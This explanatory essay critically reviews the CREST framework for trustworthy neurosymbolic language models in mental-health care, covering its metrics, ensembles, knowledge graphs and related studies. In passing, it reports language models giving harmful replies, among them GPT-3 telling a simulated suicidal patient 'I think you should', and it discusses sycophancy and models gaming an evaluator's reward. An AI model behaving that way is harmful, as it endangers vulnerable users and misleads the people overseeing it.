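# CREST: Manas Gaur and Amit Sheth's framework for trustworthy neurosymbolic AI

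## What is CREST, and what problem is it meant to solve?

CREST is a framework for building AI systems that people can trust where a wrong answer may hurt someone, above all in health care. Computer scientists Manas Gaur and Amit Sheth proposed it. The name stands for consistency, reliability, user-level explainability, safety and trust, which should follow from the other four. User-level explainability means giving explanations in concepts that the user, such as a clinician, already works with. The framework is for systems called large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT. These are neural networks that developers train on text to predict the next word and then usually tune to follow instructions.

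Gaur and Sheth present CREST in *Building Trustworthy NeuroSymbolic AI Systems*, which was posted as a preprint in December 2023 and published in *AI Magazine* in 2024 (volume 45, number 1, pages 139–155). They argue that a trustworthy system needs both statistical methods, which learn from data, and symbolic methods, which work on knowledge that people have written down. In their view, LLMs, which are statistical, remain black boxes even after human feedback and instruction tuning, and ChatGPT can still produce unsafe replies despite its guardrails.

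Gaur and Sheth have worked together for years. Gaur completed his PhD under Sheth at the University of South Carolina in 2022 and is an assistant professor at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), according to UMBC's staff page, *Manas Gaur*. He already held that post when CREST appeared, while Sheth was a professor at South Carolina and founding director of its AI institute. By February 2026, Sheth had become founding director of the Indian AI Research Organisation while keeping his South Carolina chair (Sharma, 2026, *Indian AI Research Organisation’s Founding Director, Dr Amit Sheth, In Conversation*). *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (Shelat, Salvi and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 paper on suicide risk that Gaur and Sheth co-wrote, lists Sheth only at the Indian organisation.

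### Neural networks, knowledge graphs and questionnaires

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols such as rules, definitions and graphs of facts. It interests many researchers besides Gaur and Sheth. In July 2025, 34 specialists spent a week at Dagstuhl in Germany for *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, a seminar on combining deep learning with knowledge graphs.

Sheth, Roy and Gaur (2023), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, argue for combining neural networks with explicit symbols because each suits a different task. Neural networks are very good at perception, which turns raw data into symbols, as when a person recognises a word or a digit. Cognition uses background knowledge to reason, plan and draw analogies, and they think explicit symbols serve better there. They concede that a model like GPT-4 might pick up the necessary knowledge from text alone, but they worry that nobody could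 reliably check whether it had, because the knowledge would be somewhere in the network's weights. With a written rule or a graph, an auditor can trace how the knowledge was used. This auditing argument is the stronger half of their case, because someone who expects larger LLMs to learn all of medicine unaided can still want a way to check their reasoning.

A knowledge graph stores facts as subject, relation and object, for example "driving, requires, licence". *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks* (2021) formally defines it as a labelled graph whose vertices represent entities and whose edges represent relations between them. In medicine, the entities include disorders and symptoms. A system can look up the important phrases of a patient's message in a clinical graph, follow the edges from each phrase to broader concepts, and show a clinician the resulting tree as an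 explanation.

Process knowledge consists of the steps or questions that experts follow in a task. In *Process Knowledge-Infused AI*, Sheth, Gaur and colleagues (2022) stress the order of these steps because a knowledge graph has structure but no sequence, so it can give a chatbot context without determining what it should ask next. In one of their examples, mental-health professionals tagged and ranked possible follow-up questions for each item on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire. The system should establish whether the person has the symptom, then how often, then what may be causing it, then what remedies the person has tried, and only then ask about other symptoms. Without such a path, they argue, a language model trained on general text asks the kind of questions found online, which a professional would not ask.

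The most important questionnaire for CREST is the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire). Its nine questions ask how often over the past two weeks a person has had symptoms such as low mood, poor sleep or loss of interest. Each answer scores 0 to 3, and the total indicates the severity of depression. Clinicians use the PHQ-9 both to assess patients and to explain their assessments, and *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Clinician-friendly Explanations* (2023) bases a learning method on this practice. If a model reports which of the nine questions a patient's words answer, a clinician can check the report item by item. There is rather little "process" in the PHQ-9, though, because it is a flat list and its total is the same whatever order the questions are asked in. The Columbia scale for suicide risk, which Gaur and Sheth also favour, branches like a flow chart, with six conditions that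 determine four outcomes.

CREST grew out of a longer programme of putting such knowledge into neural networks, called knowledge-infused learning, which was the subject of Gaur's dissertation. Gaur, Faldu and Sheth (2020), in *Semantics of the Black-Box*, show the kind of error that motivated this work. They gave a pre-trained network a passage whose writer complains that others insist on a diagnosis of depression, although manic episodes are not characteristic of depression. When asked whether the writer suffers from depression, the network answered yes, but the correct answer was no. The word "depression" appears throughout the passage, but answering correctly requires a fact about how two conditions differ, and users had no way to see whether the network had that fact.

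Their remedy had three degrees. In shallow infusion, designers use outside knowledge only to improve the numerical representations of words that go into the network. In semi-deep infusion, they use it to guide training, through the network's attention mechanism or through constraints on what the network may learn. In deep infusion, they add knowledge at different levels of abstraction to different layers of the network. CREST extends the programme to LLMs. Gaur, Tsamoura and colleagues (2024), in *KiL 2024*, used its vocabulary in the subtitle of that year's workshop on knowledge-infused learning, "Towards Consistent, Reliable, Explainable, and Safe LLMs". Gaur and Sheth (2026) have since written a textbook on the programme for Cambridge University Press.

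### One question, twenty times

To motivate CREST, Gaur and Sheth offer two tests to show that LLMs were not yet trustworthy. In one, they repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model in the ChatGPT family, the same question about panic attacks and a relationship. The model gave a harmful reply in 6 of 20 runs.

This is fine as a demonstration that the problem exists. It also shows why a quick trial of a chatbot can mislead. If the true failure rate is 30%, a clinic that asks the question only five times has about a one in six chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), and could easily come away satisfied with the model.

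Gaur and Sheth then go a good deal further, to an estimate of 9 million people harmed. The sum runs as follows:

100 million users × 30% × 0.3 = 9 million

They start from 100 million users, take 30% of them (30 million people), and multiply by 0.3, the share of harmful replies in the test.

Twenty runs are too few to support this estimate. With 6 harmful replies in 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 15% to 52%, so with sampling error alone, the same calculation could give anything from about 4.4 million to 15.6 million. The interval also assumes that the runs are independent, which would be false if the question was asked repeatedly in one conversation, where each reply can influence the next.

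More runs would narrow the interval but not fix the larger problem, which is that the estimate rests on a single question. Twenty thousand runs would give a very precise failure rate for a question about panic attacks and a relationship, but no information about how the model handles insomnia, medication, or the other things people ordinarily type into a chatbot. The calculation requires the average failure rate across the questions users actually ask. The rate for one question, perhaps chosen because it caused trouble, could be far above or below that average.

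The calculation also treats each harmful reply as one harmed person. Some people will ignore bad advice, ask again, or talk to a friend, while others may ask many times and get several bad replies. Estimating harm would require a sample of real questions, several runs of each, clinicians to grade the replies, and some evidence of what readers do with them. The 9 million figure is best read as a reminder that a modest failure rate produces many harmful replies when a hundred million people use the product. The case for checking an LLM before patients use it does not depend on the exact figure.

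### Seven models and a corpus of moral rules

For a broader test, Gaur and Sheth ran seven LLMs on 20,000 samples from *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of moral judgments about chatbot replies. The corpus contains about 38,000 pairs, each made up of a question from the Reddit forum AskReddit and an answer from one of three older chatbots. For each pair, three annotators working independently each wrote a "rule of thumb", a short general judgment about right and wrong that bears on the reply. The corpus holds 99,000 distinct rules.

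Gaur and Sheth mainly measured the tone of the models' replies and the similarity between the rule a model reported learning and the reference rule from the corpus. The similarity stayed below 0.5, which they took as a sign that the models had not properly learned the rules.

A figure below 0.5 means less than it seems to, because several rules can fit one exchange and they can contradict each other. One chatbot in the corpus, asked whether it smokes marijuana illegally, replies that it does, to relax. The annotations include a rule that breaking the law is wrong and a rule that trying recreational drugs is okay. A model that produced one of these rules would score poorly against the other. Ziems and colleagues allowed for this in their own experiments by comparing each machine-written rule with all three human ones and keeping the best score.

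The scale of Gaur and Sheth's 0.5 score is also unclear. On BERTScore, a common measure of how close two texts are in meaning, Ziems and colleagues found that a rule drawn at random from their training data scored 89.6 out of 100 against the reference rules, while their best trained model scored only 93.5. Human judges saw a much bigger gap. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the random rules 2.37 for relevance and the best models about 4. So almost all of the measure's useful range lies within four points near the top. If the 0.5 were on the same scale, all seven LLMs would have done far worse than a randomly drawn rule, which is implausible for models that write fluent English. Gaur and Sheth presumably used a different scale, so readers need a baseline, such as the score of a random rule, to know whether 0.5 is poor.

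Even with a baseline, it is doubtful that these measures capture what CREST is about, because a reply's tone does not show whether it is harmful. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is asked about its latest romantic interest and answers that it has discovered how much it loves its sister. The reply is warm and would not be immoral on its own, but it is wrong as an answer to that question. Conversely, a blunt warning not to stop a medicine suddenly may sound negative but be what the patient should hear.

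A model is consistent if it gives the same answer in substance when someone asks the same question in other words. Testing this would mean giving a model paraphrases and comparing its answers with each other. Gaur and Sheth instead compared a model's rule with an annotator's rule, which tests whether the model can restate a rule, not whether it is consistent. A model could state the same unorthodox rule every time and score badly despite being perfectly consistent, or it could recite the reference rule and then ignore it in its next reply. The small test with 20 runs comes closer to measuring consistency, because the question stayed fixed while the replies changed.

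The complaint applies to other tests too. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations of moral competence mostly check whether a model matches human judgments, which may not be enough to assess the reasoning it needs in real use. Scoring a model by how closely its output matches an annotator's sentence is a fairly clear example of what they criticise.

It is also unclear what Gaur and Sheth actually ran. The preprint mentions 1,000 iterations for each sample, which, read literally, means 140 million replies across 20,000 samples and seven models. That is an enormous number for a motivating example. The 1,000 may refer to something smaller, such as a subset of the samples, but the wording is unclear. This matters because 1,000 replies to one prompt would be very useful for measuring how far a model agrees with itself, and neither tone nor similarity to a reference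 rule measures that. The text also names only six of the seven models, and it contradicts the caption of its own chart on whether the scores on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, were low or good.

Finally, both tests measured models from 2023, and their results should not be applied to later ones. *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025) tested newer models on 100 questions in each of five categories, in six languages, and found GPT-5 well ahead of the other leading models. It did not rerun CREST's tests, so it does not show how GPT-5 would answer the question about panic attacks. But if leading models from the same year differ markedly on moral questions, a failure rate measured on GPT-3.5 Turbo cannot be assumed to hold for other models, and anyone who wants to use a current model with patients would have to measure it again.

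## How is CREST supposed to work?

CREST combines several LLMs with an evaluator that checks their output against written knowledge and rewards or penalises it. *Building Trustworthy NeuroSymbolic AI Systems* describes these parts in general terms, with no equations and no training objective for the whole system, so understanding how a part works requires reading other papers by Gaur, Sheth and their colleagues.

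### What the four properties mean

A consistent model should give the same advice to someone who asks "Can I stop my tablets now that I feel better?" and someone who asks "Is it fine to quit my medication, since my mood has improved?" A model that always gives the same bad advice would also be consistent, so consistency is only a minimum requirement.

Reliability is agreement within an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs the system combines into one. The idea comes from human annotation, where researchers trust a label more if two people chose it independently. Tyagi, Sarkar and Gaur (2023), in *Leveraging Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Reliability of Language Models*, treat language models as annotators and measure their reliability with Cohen's kappa:

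kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models label the same 100 posts, each marking half of them "yes", and agree on 90. If they labeled at random, they would agree on about 50, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, which is high by most conventions.

If 30 of the 90 shared answers are wrong, kappa is still 0.8, because its formula doesn't use the correct answers. One of the two models is right on each of the ten posts where they disagree, so their average accuracy across all 100 posts is only 65%. A clinic that relied on kappa alone would think the pair was very dependable.

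Tyagi and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating kappa between a model's answers and the true labels, which makes it a kind of accuracy corrected for lucky guesses. This is useful, but it doesn't measure agreement within an ensemble, and it can't be calculated for a new patient, whose true labels are unknown. The meaning of reliability has also widened since. The CREST part of *NeuroSymbolic AI for Grounding, Instructibility, and Explainability* (2025), a tutorial at the AAAI conference, places grounding, originally part of safety, under reliability, along with ensembles, bias awareness and the study of a network's internal workings.

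Explainability can be system-level or user-level. System-level explanations are for the people who build a model. Methods such as LIME and SHAP fit a simpler model to a prediction to estimate which words mattered most, which helps engineers debug the original. A clinician shown a few highlighted words still has to work out what they mean for the patient. A user-level explanation would name the symptom or the question on a clinical form.

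*A Cross Attention Approach to Diagnostic Explainability Using Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Dalal, Tilwani and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with such explanations built into the network. The model extends BERT, an older language model from Google, with nine attention blocks, one for each PHQ-9 question. Each block calculates how strongly the words of a post relate to its question. The model joins the nine results and passes them to a classifier, which labels the post as indicating depression or not. Clinicians can inspect the blocks to see which phrases matched which question.

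Dalal and colleagues object that after-the-fact explanations, such as LIME's, may be unrelated to how the model reached its answer. The objection is fair, but it partly applies to their own method, because the classifier can weight the nine results in ways that the blocks do not show. A strong match with the sleep question is therefore evidence that the post mentions sleep, but much weaker evidence that sleep affected the verdict.

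Safety consists of grounding, instructability and alignment. Grounding ties a model's output to a stated source of knowledge or instruction. An instructable model follows the instructions people give it, and an aligned one behaves as people want it to. In *Grounding From an AI and Cognitive Science Lens* (2024), Bajaj, Shalin and colleagues, including Sheth, complain that grounding has no consistent definition. They distinguish static grounding, where a system links a query to a fixed knowledge base, from dynamic grounding, where the two parties ask each other for clarification. A chatbot for patients needs both. If someone writes "I'm done", a knowledge graph can't determine whether the person means a job or their life, so the chatbot has to ask.

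Gaur and Sheth also use the term "wireheading" for keeping users happy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it for an AI taking control of its own reward signal, so that it collects the reward without doing the task. A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear is closer to what researchers usually call sycophancy. The distinction matters for CREST because the evaluator provides the rewards. Even if a developer eliminated flattery, the model could still learn to score well with the evaluator without helping anyone.

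### Asking in other words

To test consistency, Gaur and Sheth would use knowledge graphs to generate paraphrases and altered versions of an input, and check whether the model's answer changes. In their example, Flan-T5, a Google model tuned to follow instructions, rates a text about loneliness 86.6% negative but an altered version 61.8% positive.

This counts against the model only if both texts mean the same thing. A graph could connect loneliness to isolation, a near-synonym, but also to solitude, which some people enjoy, or to companionship, a remedy. Adding a mention of companionship makes a text more hopeful, so a model should rate it more positively.

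The group uses the word "paraphrase" loosely in its own data. *ProKnow* (Roy, Gaur and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that generates follow-up questions for patients with anxiety or depression. The paper's table labels the ranked GAD-7 questions "paraphrases", although one asks about causes and another about remedies. That is harmless when generating follow-up questions, but in a consistency test a model would fail for correctly giving them different answers.

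A fair test would therefore need people to confirm that each pair of texts means the same thing, or a second model to check that each text implies the other. In their 2022 article on process knowledge, Sheth and colleagues already use textual entailment, a check on whether one sentence follows from another, to keep a chatbot's questions in a logical order. CREST could run the same check in both directions on every paraphrase. The test should also include some inputs whose meaning has changed, because otherwise a model that gives every input the same answer would get a perfect score.

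### Three kinds of ensemble

CREST's ensembles can be shallow, semi-deep or deep. Tyagi and colleagues give equations for all three, using two sizes of BERT.

A shallow ensemble takes a weighted average of the models' probabilities. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.4, equal weights produce 0.55, and the ensemble answers "yes". A semi-deep ensemble combines the models earlier. It joins the lists of numbers they use to represent a sentence (768 from the smaller BERT and 1,024 from the larger), compresses the result to 100 numbers, and trains a small network on them.

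The deep ensemble adds knowledge from Wikipedia and ConceptNet, a graph of common-sense facts. For each sentence it calculates a reward R from cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

R = β × cos(ConceptNet, sentence) + (1 − β) × cos(Wikipedia, sentence)

Here β sets the balance between the two sources. The reward then enters the loss, the quantity that training is supposed to minimise:

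loss = average of [y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)] × R

where y is the true label (0 or 1) and ŷ is the predicted probability of a 1. The formula lacks the minus sign that Tyagi and colleagues include in the loss for their semi-deep ensemble. Without it, and with a positive R, minimising the loss would push the network towards wrong answers. Restoring it creates another problem. They want training to maximise R, but with the minus sign a larger R makes the loss larger.

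The formula makes sense if R is a fixed weight for each sentence, so that the network learns most from sentences that resemble the entries in the graphs. But R then depends only on the input, so it cannot reward an answer for agreeing with the graph, which is what CREST's evaluator should do. It is also unclear what the similarity measures. The ConceptNet, Wikipedia and BERT numbers come from separate systems, and Tyagi and colleagues compress each set to 100 numbers without describing any step that would make them comparable.

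Shallow ensembles are by far the easiest to build with commercial LLMs because they need only the models' outputs. The other two types, as Tyagi and colleagues define them, need access to internal representations, which the makers of closed models generally do not provide.

Using an ensemble can also conflict with seeking a high kappa. Three models might each be right 70% of the time on yes/no questions and say "yes" half the time. If they always give the same answer, kappa is 1, but a majority vote is still right only 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the kappa between any two is 0.16, but the vote is right 78% of the time. Ensembles help when their members make different mistakes, so a developer who picks models for high agreement may lose this benefit.

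*Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) acknowledges that diversity helps but warns that a model far out of line with the rest can damage the result. It looks for outliers by leaving out each model in turn and checking how much agreement rises. This is a reasonable way to find a broken model, but on a hard question the outlier may be the only model that is right, and measuring agreement alone can't distinguish the two cases.

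### Three ways to add knowledge

One way to use a knowledge graph is to train an LLM on its facts along with ordinary text. This may make the model better informed, but the facts end up in its weights, where nobody can audit them. In their 2023 article on neurosymbolic AI, Sheth and colleagues give a low rating for user explainability to methods that compress a knowledge graph for use in a neural network.

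The evaluator avoids this problem by keeping the knowledge outside the LLM. It compares an output with the knowledge and rewards a match. Gaur and Sheth do not give a formula for the reward, but *ProKnow* has a worked-out relative. Its algorithm gives each candidate for the next question four scores:

- how probable the language model finds the question after the previous one
- whether it comes at the right point in the experts' order
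- how similar it is to concepts in a mental-health knowledge base
- how it compares with a "safety lexicon" of words that clinicians associate with the condition

The system adds up the scores. It asks the question if the total is above a threshold, and penalises the model otherwise.

A reward can easily go wrong in its details. For the order of questions, the formula maximises the difference in rank between the next question and the last. Taken literally, it would reward a jump from the first question to the fifth more than a step to the second. The text describes words in the lexicon as safe, but the formula minimises a question's overlap with them. The printed lexicon also seems to swap its two lists, with "melancholy" and "feeling blue" under anxiety and "terrified" and "panicky" under depression. These may only be slips in the write-up, and they are easy to spot because the rules and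 the lexicon are written down. But a system trained on them as written would learn the wrong behaviour.

CREST's remaining approach is to tune the LLM on clinical questionnaires with the Gumbel-max method, which addresses a difficulty in training a model to choose questions. Developers train a neural network by making small changes to its weights that reduce its error, and this requires the error to vary smoothly with the weights. But when the model chooses one question out of nine, a small change in the weights usually leaves the choice the same, so it doesn't show which changes would reduce the error.

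The Gumbel-max trick rewrites a random choice between options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

choice = the option i with the largest value of log pᵢ + gᵢ

gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), where each uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1

This selects every option exactly as often as its probability requires, while separating the random part (g) from the part that the network learns (p). Picking the largest value is still all or nothing, so in training developers usually replace it with a soft version, the Gumbel-softmax:

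yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

Suppose a network gives three follow-up questions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the random terms are 0.1, 1.2 and 0.3. The second question then scores highest. With the "temperature" τ at 1, the soft version gives the three questions shares of 37%, 55.5% and 7.5%. With τ at 0.1, the second question gets 98%, which is almost a definite choice. These shares change smoothly with the probabilities, so developers can train the choice of question together with the rest of the network.

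That is how the method generally works, but it is unclear how CREST would use it. Gaur and Sheth cite *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Clinician-friendly Explanations* for it, a paper that contains no Gumbel function. The method there converts a post and each questionnaire condition into lists of numbers, and counts condition j as met if

similarity(post, condition j) ≥ θⱼ

It learns only the thresholds θ, nine for the PHQ-9 and six for the Columbia scale. *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Suicidality Assessment on Social Media* (Roy, Gaur and colleagues, 2022) applies an earlier version to the Columbia scale. That version treats the questionnaire as a decision tree and weights each path by the share of annotators who chose it. If two of three annotators followed a path, its weight is about 0.66, so the model's confidence cannot exceed the level of agreement among the experts.

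Both papers use Newton's method to find the thresholds, which relies on the slope of the error. Taken literally, this cannot work, because a condition flips from unmet to met at the threshold and the error is flat on either side, so its slope there is zero. A softened threshold would solve the problem, much as the Gumbel-softmax does for choices, but neither paper gives one. The 2023 paper also offers a grid search, which tries values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and needs no slope.

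### Measuring the result

Tests for CREST have to measure more than accuracy, and earlier papers by the group offer several possible measures. *ProKnow* measures how far a model's questions depart from the experts' order and how often they match concepts in a knowledge base. Sheth and colleagues' article on process knowledge proposes a "perceived risk" measure, which penalizes errors less when the human annotators often disagree with each other. It also proposes counting matches between a model's questions and a list of harmful phrases.

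Counting harmful phrases is a poor test of safety. Roy and colleagues recall in *ProKnow* that when the health technology firm Nabla tested GPT-3, a simulated patient asked whether to kill themselves and the model replied, "I think you should". A list of harmful phrases would contain none of those words. But it could well match the ninth PHQ-9 question, which asks about thoughts of self-harm, although clinicians ask it for the patient's safety. A useful check has to consider each reply together with the message it answers.

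Gaur and Sheth admit that they know of no good measure of reliability beyond kappa. Alternatives exist, and they matter most for rare symptoms. Suppose two models each flag 5 of 100 posts for suicidal thoughts, but only 2 of those posts are the same. The models agree on 94 posts, yet kappa is just 0.37, because two models that rarely flag anything would agree on most posts by chance. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* prefers Gwet's AC1 in such cases, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.93 here.

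For a screening tool, that probably overstates the models' agreement. Between them the models flagged eight posts, but they agreed on only two. Reporting that overlap alongside either coefficient would be more informative. AC1 also shares kappa's main weakness, which is that it doesn't measure whether the models are right.

### A user who cannot read the newspaper

Gaur and Sheth illustrate the evaluator with a user who cannot concentrate on a newspaper. An LLM without an evaluator might suggest shorter articles or ask which newspaper. Those replies are sensible in ordinary conversation but do little to establish whether the user is depressed. The seventh PHQ-9 question is about trouble concentrating and gives newspapers as an example. An evaluator with the PHQ-9 could connect the message to that question and reward the LLM for asking how often this has happened over the past two weeks.

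In the full system, CREST would first test whether the models respond the same way to a paraphrase, such as "I keep rereading the same paragraph of the paper". Then the responses of the models in the ensemble would have to agree with each other. Kappa measures agreement between labels, but chatbots produce sentences. Two models may produce the questions "How often does this happen?" and "Has it been like this most days?", which agree in substance but not in wording. The system could have each model label many messages with the PHQ-9 question that each message answers, and calculate kappa on those labels, but Gaur and Sheth do not specify this step.

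A match can also be misleading, because similarity mostly captures the topic. "I read the newspaper every morning without any trouble" may also score high against the seventh question. *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Clinician-friendly Explanations* labels a post as depression if it meets any one of the nine conditions, so trouble with a newspaper would be enough. On the questionnaire itself, this answer adds at most 3 points out of 27, while even mild depression usually starts at 5. The trouble may also have another cause, such as needing new glasses. The evaluator should treat a match as a good reason to ask the next question rather than as a diagnosis.

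It is also unclear what a penalty does. It could change the models' weights in later training, or it could block a bad reply before the user sees it. Only blocking protects the current user, and it requires a rule for what to do when every candidate reply fails. For a message about newspapers, the system could fall back on asking the PHQ-9 question as written. If the user mentions suicide, the system needs a rule for when to stop generating replies and bring in a person.

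## Does grounding a model in knowledge support each of the four properties?

*Building Trustworthy NeuroSymbolic AI Systems* claims that knowledge supports all four properties. Graphs and rules are meant to help an LLM recognise a reworded question, help the models in an ensemble agree, supply the concepts for explanations, and keep replies within experts' guidelines. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

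### An audit of 31 techniques

The most telling evidence comes from the 2026 paper on suicide risk that Gaur and Sheth co-wrote with Shelat and colleagues. They tested 31 common techniques on 1,635 clinician-annotated Reddit posts by 153 people. For each post, a system had to choose one of four risk levels, pick out the words that justified it, and decide which of 24 clinical factors, such as hopelessness or a recent loss, the post showed.

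Several of the techniques resemble parts of CREST, including ensembles, written clinical definitions, a layer of named concepts and hand-written rules. But this was not a test of CREST, because most of the models were fairly small text classifiers and no evaluator rewarded or penalised them.

The team changed one thing at a time and never put the same person's posts in both the training and the test data. Three runs of one recipe, differing only in the random seed, scored from 0.5176 to 0.6125 on the clinical factors, on a 0-to-1 scale. A developer who ran a model once before and once after a change could easily mistake a gap of that size for progress. To detect smaller effects, the team scored pairs of systems on the same posts, repeated this over many samples of authors, and usually accepted a change only if it scored higher in at least 80% of the samples.

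Five of the 31 techniques worked in the audit. Twelve had no measurable effect, six made results worse, and the other eight gave mixed or unresolved results. Because the audit had so few authors, the twelve may have had effects too small to detect. It also covered only one task.

### Consistency

Gaur and Sheth argue that knowledge can help a model interpret a question the same way when its wording changes. ChatGPT was unsure whether girls should be "given the car", but confident that they should be "allowed to drive the car". A graph that links cars to driving, and driving to a licence, would connect both questions to the same facts.

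This argument is strongest when a system turns each message into entries in a graph and computes its answer from those entries alone. Two wordings that lead to the same entries must then get the same answer. But CREST doesn't guarantee either step, because a neural network may link two paraphrases to different entries, and the LLM that writes the reply still sees the original words.

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites a study by Hager and colleagues in which the performance of clinical LLMs varied by 8% to 50% depending on phrasing. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether phrasing still matters when a model is given the evidence. They used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system adds relevant documents to the prompt, but chose the documents themselves so that every version of a question came with the same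 clinical trial abstracts. They then asked eight LLMs, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another LLM judged which way each answer said the evidence pointed.

When the models answered the same positive question twice, the two answers agreed 76.2% of the time. When one question was positive and the other negative, agreement fell to 72.0%. The effect of framing is real but modest, and it grew when a simulated patient kept pressing the point over several turns. The first figure may be more worrying, because almost a quarter of the pairs disagreed even though the question and the evidence were identical. Some of that disagreement could be error by the judging model. All the models had the documents, so the figures don't measure how much the documents helped, but they do show that good evidence isn't enough to make a model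 consistent.

A consistent answer can also be wrong. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a harmless sentence before each question, such as a remark about tourists before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace, and measured how far the answers shifted. Across 16 models, stable answers were more likely to be right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer to the arithmetic questions, the right one was more stable about 92% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On high-school statistics, it was more stable only 60% of the time, partly because the models shared some misconceptions and repeated them consistently.

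A knowledge graph could add misconceptions of its own. Gaur and Sheth give the example of a user who has asked about Xanax and later reports drowsiness and hallucinations. If the graph links drowsiness to poor sleep but not to the drug, the system could give the same advice about bedtime however the user words the message, and so pass a paraphrase test while missing a possible side effect.

### Reliability

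Gaur and Sheth expect models trained on different text to contain different knowledge and so fill each other's gaps. They add that an ensemble also needs outside knowledge to guide it, since averaging black-box models isn't enough.

The audit supports the case for ensembles, provided that the members differ. Averaging two runs of the same recipe gave a score of 0.5755, lower than either run alone (0.6038 and 0.5782). Shelat and colleagues also added two models with other architectures to a group of nine that shared one architecture and had stopped improving. This raised the group's score by 0.0157, and the larger group scored higher on 93% of the samples. One of the added models was about a quarter the size of the original nine and scored only 0.4078 alone, against 0.61 to 0.64 for them. It helped because its errors fell on different posts, but a developer who chose members by their individual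 scores would have left it out.

Commercial LLMs from different companies may be less varied than they seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

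*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If the three models' errors are equally large and average out to zero, the variance of their mean error, relative to that of one model, is

(1 + 2 × 0.77) / 3 ≈ 0.85

Consulting all three removes about 15% of the error variance, compared with 67% for three independent forecasters. The problem is probably smaller in other tasks, because in forecasting a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The paper takes its correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier work, so the comparison with people is rough.

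Exam questions avoid that difficulty. When models failed a question in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which the paper takes as a sign that the group "knows" the answer but voting can't recover it. That inference is somewhat doubtful, because 15 models guessing independently among four options would include a correct answer 98.7% of the time.

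Still, these results help Gaur and Sheth's case in one respect. If voting can't fix mistakes the models share, something outside the models has to, and a knowledge graph is a reasonable candidate. But if every model in the ensemble learns from the same graph, they can all pick up its errors, and agreement would rise whether the graph was right or wrong. A high kappa in such an ensemble is therefore weaker evidence that the answers are correct than the same kappa between models with separate sources.

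### Facts the model has not seen

Grounding can make answers more accurate, which matters more than making them agree. One of the stronger positive results comes from *Combating LLM Hallucinations using Hypergraph-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). Its system stores medical knowledge in a hypergraph, where one link can join more than two items, such as a drug, a disease and a dose. On a neurology dataset, it improved the accuracy of six LLMs by an average of 12.3% compared with using them directly, and beat an ordinary graph method by 6.3%.

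How a system searches the graph matters too. *ReGraM* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) first picks out the part of a medical graph relevant to the question and reasons only within it. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 8.04 points higher than another graph method's, and it produced 42.9% fewer hallucinations. Because both methods use a graph, the comparison doesn't show how much a graph adds to a model without one.

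In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) gave four OpenAI models access to PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes, and tested them on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. No model's score rose or fell by more than 3.4 points. GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% alone and 92.0% when another model searched the graph for it. Each test had 150 to 200 questions, enough to detect a large gain, though they might have missed one of a few points.

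They then built a graph of invented drugs and diseases. The models scored 21% to 23% on four-option questions without the graph, about what guessing would give, and 99% to 100% with it. Because the facts were invented, the models couldn't have learned them in training, so the improvement can be attributed to the graph. But the questions were easy with the graph, which contained the answers. A simple lookup with no LLM also scored 100% in a related test.

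The graph had less room to help with real new drugs. On 13 drugs approved in 2026, the models were right about 84% of the time without it, apparently because drug names contain clues. For example, the ending "-penem" marks a family of antibiotics. The graph clearly mattered for pivekimab sunirine, whose name gives no hint that it treats a rare blood cancer. Without the graph, the models got it right in 1 of 12 attempts. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru work for the company that makes the graph software, so they had little reason to play down its benefits.

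*Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 1,800 runs on business tasks. Structured knowledge helped about twice as much in Vietnamese settings as in English ones, where the models presumably already knew more. Tuan and Sanyal were testing their own platform, so this is only modest support.

The implication is a little awkward for CREST because the PHQ-9 and the best-known medical graphs are public, and current LLMs were probably trained on much of their content. Adding a clinic's own procedures, a recent change in guidance or a patient's history would be more promising. Public knowledge can still help by making clear what the task requires.

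### Explainability

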